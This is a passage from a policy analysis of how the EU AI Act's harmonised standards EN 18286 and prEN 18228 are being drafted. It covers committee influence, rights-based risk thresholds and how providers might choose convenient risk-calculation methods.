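The membership counts put all companies in one group, though most will use the standards without having helped to write them. *Making digital regulation work* (2025), by Kilian, Jäck and Ebel, draws on in-depth interviews with 23 organisations that develop AI. The organisations worried most about the cost of compliance, the complexity of the standards and the short time available to apply them. According to the paper, well-designed standards can also benefit companies by putting competitors on an equal footing and saving them the expense of devising their own technical solutions.

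Companies facing new duties have a reason to stress the burden, so these interviews are better evidence of companies' fears than of what compliance will cost. They provide little evidence about who controls the drafting, but they give some reason to doubt that business as a whole gains from weak or late standards. One of Gornet's interviewees argued that harmonised standards mainly help small companies, because large ones can afford to prove compliance in other ways. On that reasoning, a vague standard would hurt a small recruitment-software firm more than it would hurt Microsoft.

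Some of the experts Gornet interviewed accused large companies of exploiting this difference by arguing over single words until others gave up, or by removing firm requirements. One expert defended industry's role, saying it drives standardisation through its innovation and the resources it can commit. Both sides were describing JTC 21 in general, and because they are anonymous, readers cannot tell whether any of them had Working Group 2 in mind.

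### From presence to influence

Committee members do not necessarily help write the standards. One of Gornet's interviewees estimated that about fifteen people were active across all of JTC 21's working groups. A member of a national AI committee told Corporate Europe Observatory that some twenty people there kept track of the work and at most five did any writing. If these estimates are even roughly right, the makeup of a list of 143 or 218 names is weak evidence of who drafts a given clause.

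The committee's decision process also favours people who coordinate. JTC 21 works by consensus, which its experts understand as broad agreement without sustained opposition, so a few determined objectors can hold up a proposal. One of Gornet's interviewees described presenting an idea and having seven people from different countries object within seconds. All seven worked for the same team leader at one company. Corporate Europe Observatory reports a nearly identical story, possibly from the same witness, so the two accounts should not be counted as separate evidence. Other people in both studies had seen colleagues from one company support each other while representing different countries.

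SBS, the small-business organisation, convenes Working Group 2, running its meetings and steering it towards consensus. The group's formal positions therefore do not fit a simple picture of control by large technology companies. SBS and ETUC also started JTC 21's inclusiveness group inside Working Group 2 in January 2023, and it later moved to the committee's strategic advisory group. A trade unionist chairs the inclusiveness group, and a representative of ANEC recently became co-chair. ANEC has experts in every working group, while ECOS mostly just follows the work.

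Trade unions have had some influence from these positions, though the evidence is limited. Filip, who worked for Huawei, credited Saint-Aubin with shaping the agenda of an international working group on trustworthy AI and directing it towards decent work. Natalia Giorgi of ETUC told Corporate Europe Observatory that gathering members' feedback while attending meetings was a full-time job. ETUC's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2024) reports that at an invitation-only webinar in March 2024, two consumer organisations asked EU institutions, industry and standards bodies where to draw the line between fundamental rights and standards. None of these accounts links a clause of EN 18286 or prEN 18228 to a union or consumer proposal.

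The clearest evidence of a struggle concerns the quality management standard. An expert active in both European and international standardisation told Corporate Europe Observatory that large American technology companies had pushed hard for JTC 21 to adopt the international standard ISO/IEC 42001. A Microsoft employee had edited that standard and was also the editor of the JTC 21 project. Other experts objected that ISO/IEC 42001 covered an organisation's processes, whereas the Act regulates products. They eventually agreed to go through it line by line, keeping the text where it fitted and departing from it elsewhere. The dispute delayed the start of work by more than a year.

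The companies did not get what they reportedly wanted, because the Commission judged ISO/IEC 42001 unsuitable for Article 17 and JTC 21 wrote EN 18286 instead. The main source is anonymous, but the committee's chair, Sebastian Hallensleben, confirmed on the record that the international standard fitted the Act badly. The episode suggests that the Commission's power to refuse to cite a standard can outweigh a numerical advantage on the committee. Large companies may still have gained from the delay and from having an international text as the starting point.

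A similar dispute arose over the meaning of risk, which is central to prEN 18228. International standards treat risk as risk to the organisation. The same anonymous expert said this would have let companies weigh people's rights against profit, and that nobody had challenged the definition internationally until it came up in JTC 21.

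## Comparisons with product-safety standards and with the published texts

The AI Act treats AI as a product, so one way to judge its standards is to compare them with standards for older products. Pouget and Zuhdi (2024) made this comparison in *AI and Product Safety Standards Under the EU AI Act*, written for the Carnegie Endowment, an international affairs think tank. Hadrien Pouget had co-written the explainer on standard-setting, and Ranj Zuhdi is a consultant on software for medical devices. The paper came out in March 2024, before either standard was open to public comment, so its predictions can be checked against the later texts.

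### The risk matrix and why rights do not fit it

A medical device maker first lists a product's hazards, including those from misuse. It then rates each hazardous situation for severity and likelihood, and looks up the two ratings in a grid. A risk acceptability policy sets how acceptable each combination is. The severity and likelihood levels below follow Pouget and Zuhdi's examples, but the acceptability ratings in the cells are only illustrative.

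| Severity | Unlikely | Possible | Very likely |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negligible: no injury, or passing discomfort | accept | accept | reduce |
| Moderate: minor injury that needs treatment | accept | reduce | reject |
| Significant: serious injury, permanent impairment or death | reduce | reject | reject |

If risk remains after the manufacturer has tried to reduce it, the manufacturer must show that its safeguards match the state of the art and that the benefits outweigh the risk. It can draw on clinical literature and detailed guidance from medical regulators. After the product goes on sale, the manufacturer keeps monitoring it and corrects any risk rating that proves too low.

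The grid depends on its severity scale, and no accepted scale exists for fundamental rights. Doctors can largely agree on what counts as permanent impairment, but a provider of recruitment software has to decide which of the roughly fifty rights in the EU Charter are relevant, how serious an interference with each would be, and what benefit could justify it. Pouget and Zuhdi point out that courts usually settle such questions, and that the answers vary between EU countries. The general risk standard ISO 31000 and its AI counterpart ISO/IEC 23894 call for risk acceptability criteria but give little help in setting them.

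Experience from other sectors is of limited use here. Medical-device rules encourage manufacturers to include diverse groups in clinical studies, but they do so because disparities affect patients' health. According to *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026), which cites the Commission's Joint Research Centre, no other product standards under the New Legislative Framework have had to build in fundamental rights.

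### A worked example of the 20 percent rule

Pouget and Zuhdi wanted the Commission to supply the missing scale through guidelines or common specifications. The Commission would define levels of severity for different rights and work with civil society on thresholds. In their hypothetical example, a consistent 20 percent disparity in scores between protected groups would require further investigation in systems that evaluate job performance or applicants. The threshold might be much lower for access to medical services.

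Suppose a recruitment tool gives men an average score of 60 and women an average of 48. The gap is 12 points, or 20 percent of the higher score, so the provider would have to investigate. If the provider were free to choose its own limit, it could choose 25 percent, for example. The tool would then pass, and women's average could fall almost to 45 before the provider had to act.

The example also shows that a percentage rule must specify which score to divide by, since the same 12 points are a 25 percent gap when divided by the lower score. Pouget and Zuhdi did not specify this. Their rule also would not prohibit the tool, because an investigation might find a legitimate reason for the difference.

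### Why AI tests are hard to verify

CEN and CENELEC expect requirements to be "objectively verifiable", meaning precise enough for an assessor to check without personal judgement. Pouget and Zuhdi cite as a model the Commission's common specifications for medical tests that detect HIV or the virus that causes COVID-19. These state how many experiments are needed, whether laypeople or experts should run them, what to measure and what result is good enough.

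Engineers can similarly check conventional software by breaking it into parts and testing each against its specification. Most machine-learning systems cannot be broken down this way, so developers have to infer their behavior from extensive tests, which may reveal little about unfamiliar situations. The functional-safety standard for software, IEC 61508-3, recommends against using AI in safety-critical systems for this reason.

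Even when a requirement is measurable, a provider may not know what it has to do. IEEE 7001, a standard for autonomous systems, defines five levels of transparency that an assessor can check, but it does not link them to the level of risk. A provider can therefore prove that it has reached level three without knowing whether that is enough.

Pouget and Zuhdi recommended that standards bodies state which technologies and uses each standard covers, and that sector standards adapt the general ones. They also wanted the EU to invest in AI expertise at market surveillance authorities and notified bodies, because imprecise standards leave more to the judgement of the people who apply them. For general-purpose models, they asked for clearer rules on what the original developer must tell companies that build on its model.

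### The Joint Research Centre's criteria

Later in 2024 the Commission's own research service published a policy brief on what the standards should look like. The Joint Research Centre's *Harmonised Standards for the European AI Act* (2024) lists six characteristics. Standards should:

- address risks to individuals, where existing international standards tend to protect the organisation's objectives
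- focus on AI systems as products, from conception to use
- set clear requirements that an assessor can verify
- apply across sectors as far as possible
- cover current techniques, including systems built on general-purpose models
- work together as a set

The brief gives its authors' views, not the Commission's official position. It is still a useful guide to what the Commission was likely to accept, but it is not an outside assessment.

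On risk management, the JRC asked for less than Pouget and Zuhdi did. It accepted that a standard need not prescribe specific safeguards for every AI system. It wanted the standard to set clear requirements for the process and its outcomes, and providers to show that their safeguards work by using tests with suitable metrics and thresholds. That leaves open who decides whether a threshold is suitable.

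### What EN 18286 means by quality

Independent analysis of EN 18286 is scarce. The publicly available text is CEN's October 2025 draft, which JTC 21 revised before publication, so the details below may differ in the final version. For example, the published scope omits the draft's reference to "improvement" of a quality management system and adds that the standard is mainly for providers of high-risk systems.

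The draft of EN 18286 defines quality as a set of characteristics that fulfils regulatory requirements. A note contrasts this with ISO 9001, the general quality management standard, where quality includes what customers expect. For example, recruitment software that unlawfully screens out older applicants would not be a quality product under EN 18286, even if it satisfied employers.

CMS's *The first draft AI Act standard for public consultation*, a law firm's guide for companies, goes through the draft clause by clause. It finds that the draft, unlike ISO/IEC 42001, focuses on the conformity of each AI system. A provider must turn its legal duties into specific requirements for the system and link them to tests with acceptance criteria. The draft adds procedures for monitoring systems in use, keeping technical documentation and reporting serious incidents within the legal deadlines of two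 to fifteen days.

Another difference is that a harmonised standard, unlike ISO/IEC 42001, may not let providers pick controls from a list at their own discretion, as Adam Leon Smith explains in *prEN 18286, Artificial Intelligence*. Smith was among the JTC 21 experts whom Galvagna interviewed, so his view is an informed insider's. *Self-Certification of High-Risk AI Systems* (2026), a study of facial emotion recognition, also warns that an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate does not show that a particular AI system complies with the Act.

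Annex ZA of a harmonised standard shows which clauses cover which parts of the law. CMS's summary of the draft annex lists clauses for the opening sentence of Article 17(1) and for all thirteen required elements, (a) to (m). The summary does not list the later paragraphs of Article 17, which mainly adapt the duty to the provider's size and to quality systems it already has under other laws.

Coverage is thinnest for element (g), the risk management system. CMS matches it to clause 8.1 and advises providers to use prEN 18228, which is unfinished. The draft quality standard has no normative references (other standards that users must also apply), so it does not make prEN 18228 compulsory. Providers may use other standards or their own technical solutions to meet the essential requirements if they record their reasons and any gaps. A company could therefore follow EN 18286 in full, choose its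 own method for judging risk, and still have no presumption of conformity with Article 9.

The draft's wording also reflects the doubt about Article 17. Annex ZA's title refers to the essential requirements the standard covers, but clause 4.4.2 places those requirements in a part of the Act that does not include Article 17.

The draft does address people's rights. Annex A encourages providers to consult affected people from the start of a project through to validation, and to record how the results influenced the design. However, the annex is informative, which means it offers guidance but sets no requirements of its own.

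### What prEN 18228 leaves to providers

The draft risk management standard adopts the product-safety method that Pouget and Zuhdi described. The May 2026 text, in the sample from iTeh Standards, takes its definition of a risk management file from EN ISO 14971, the risk management standard for medical devices. It also states that it is not for managing risks faced by organisations, which settles the dispute over whose risks the standard covers.

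The draft lets providers set acceptance levels, which is consistent with Pouget and Zuhdi's account of the drafters' reluctance. Clause 4.4 covers criteria for individual residual risks and for the overall residual risk separately. The criteria must be objective but can still be lenient, since a 25 percent limit on score gaps is as easy to measure as a 20 percent limit.

Annex C deals directly with rights, with one part on differences in how they are protected and another on how to establish acceptability criteria for interferences with them. Annex D discusses the objective evidence behind such criteria. Both annexes go further than the older standards that Pouget and Zuhdi criticised, but they are informative, so an authority could use them to question a provider's reasoning, though not as binding limits.

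An earlier version of prEN 18228 gave more detail about severity, and the October 2025 draft of EN 18286 borrowed several of its definitions. The EN 18286 draft says that assessing the severity of a risk to rights includes considering the nature and strength of the harm, how many people it puts at risk and whether anyone can remedy it. Providers also have to consider whether the people at risk are under 18 or disproportionately exposed. These factors would help a provider rank harms, but they do not set a threshold between "moderate" and "significant" harm.

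Verification means confirming with evidence that a requirement has been met. The borrowed definition also listed ways to check risks to rights, such as consulting affected people or civil society groups, having independent experts review the risks, and consulting the bodies that enforce rights. The definition in the May 2026 draft has no such list, and the material on rights has moved from the earlier Annexes D and F to Annex C. The drafters may have put the list elsewhere, so its absence does not prove that they weakened the standard. It matters whether consultation remains as a requirement or only as advice, because affected people are the most likely to notice harms that a provider has overlooked.

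Few outside assessments of the May draft are public. In CEN-CENELEC's *European standards supporting the AI Act*, the trade union confederation ETUC says prEN 18228 is important for workers because it will apply to high-risk AI used in the workplace. According to CEN-CENELEC, ETUC's task force reviewed earlier versions of both standards on 13 June 2025 and sent Working Group 2 a joint set of comments.

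Pouget and Zuhdi quote an older argument by the consumer body ANEC and the digital rights network EDRi that decisions with severe implications for people's rights must stay within the democratic process. The draft prEN 18228 is partly consistent with this, because the standards bodies do not set the limits. But it gives the first decision to companies, which are no more democratic than the standards bodies.

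### How a provider could choose a convenient method

A provider can influence the result through the way it calculates risk, before it sets any limit. Gasiola, Cen and Zufall (2026) call this "risk hacking" in *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act*. The Act defines risk as the combination of the probability of harm and its severity, and they show that all three parts of that definition are open to interpretation.

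Probability depends on what the provider counts as one event. Suppose a recruitment tool has a 0.01 percent chance of wrongly rejecting an applicant because of a disability, and it screens 20,000 people a year. If the errors are independent, the chance of at least one such rejection during the year is 1 − 0.9999²⁰⁰⁰⁰, or about 86 percent. Both figures are correct, and a provider that wants a low rating will prefer the lower one. The numbers are illustrative, but Gasiola and colleagues describe the same ambiguity.

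They also warn about missing data. If a provider estimates probability only from harms it has observed, it will assign a probability of zero to any harm it has never recorded, so it gains by collecting less information.

Severity has no natural unit when the harm is to free expression or privacy. Gasiola and colleagues suggest ranking interferences instead of pricing them, as courts do when they weigh one right against another. The remaining question is how to combine severity with probability. The usual formula for expected risk multiplies the two for each possible event and adds up the results:

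Expected risk = Σ P(E) × s(E)

Here P(E) is the probability of event E and s(E) is its severity. The formula can give a rare catastrophe the same score as a frequent nuisance. On an illustrative scale, a harm with severity 1,000 and a probability of 0.1 percent scores 1, as does a harm with severity 2 and a probability of 50 percent.

Gasiola and colleagues argue that the Act points to a "severity-first" approach, in which the assessor considers severity before probability. They note that the Act bans some practices because of how gravely they affect rights, regardless of how likely the harm is. They also recommend that assessors estimate probability under several interpretations, which would make it easier to spot when someone has chosen a convenient one.

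Their argument is about incentives, and they report no case of a provider manipulating an assessment. Much of it concerns how companies classify their systems, although they extend it to risk management under Article 9. They do not examine prEN 18228, whose clause 6.3 on estimating risk could rule out some of these tactics. But the draft's introduction describes risk in terms of the same two components, so the ambiguity will remain unless clause 6.3 resolves it.

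### Common procedures with limits for each sector

There is a good case for keeping numerical limits out of a standard that applies to every sector. Bisconti and Galisai (2026) point out in *Standards for trustworthy AI in the European Union* that a rate of missed cases that is tolerable in content moderation would be unacceptable in medical diagnosis. Pouget and Zuhdi's own example has different thresholds for jobs and medical care. Choosing a limit is also a political decision, since a stricter one protects some people while burdening others. If JTC 21 wrote 20 percent into prEN 18228, it would be making that decision for uses as different as hiring and border control.

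Bisconti and Galisai propose two layers of standards. General standards would set out the process, the types of test and the evidence a provider must keep, and sector standards would add the limits. A standard for clinical decision support, for instance, could specify how many sick patients a system must detect and how many healthy ones it must clear, and require its confidence estimates to be reliable across demographic groups.

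Bisconti and Galisai also propose a way to verify AI systems, which may give different outputs on repeated runs. Assessors would check whether a measured property, such as the error rate, stays stable when test conditions vary within set bounds, rather than require identical results. Laboratories would report how much the results vary, with confidence intervals for safety-relevant measures. This would make tests easier to repeat, but it would not determine what error rate is acceptable.

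The proposal is an argument for a design and does not include a trial on the two drafts. It looks most practical in sectors that already have measurements and a specialist regulator, such as medicine. It would be harder to apply to recruitment, because a sector standard would need someone with the authority to decide how large a gap between groups is tolerable. A specialist committee would bring more relevant knowledge to the decision than a general one, but the objection to private bodies making political choices would still apply.

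The defence of process standards is a convincing argument against a single limit for all AI, but it does not show that each provider should set its own limit. The Commission could adopt different limits for different uses, as Pouget and Zuhdi recommended. Without such limits, the recruitment company in the example could defend its 25 percent threshold by showing that it had followed the required process. If the Commission cites prEN 18228 in its present form, an authority that considered the threshold too lenient would have to show why.
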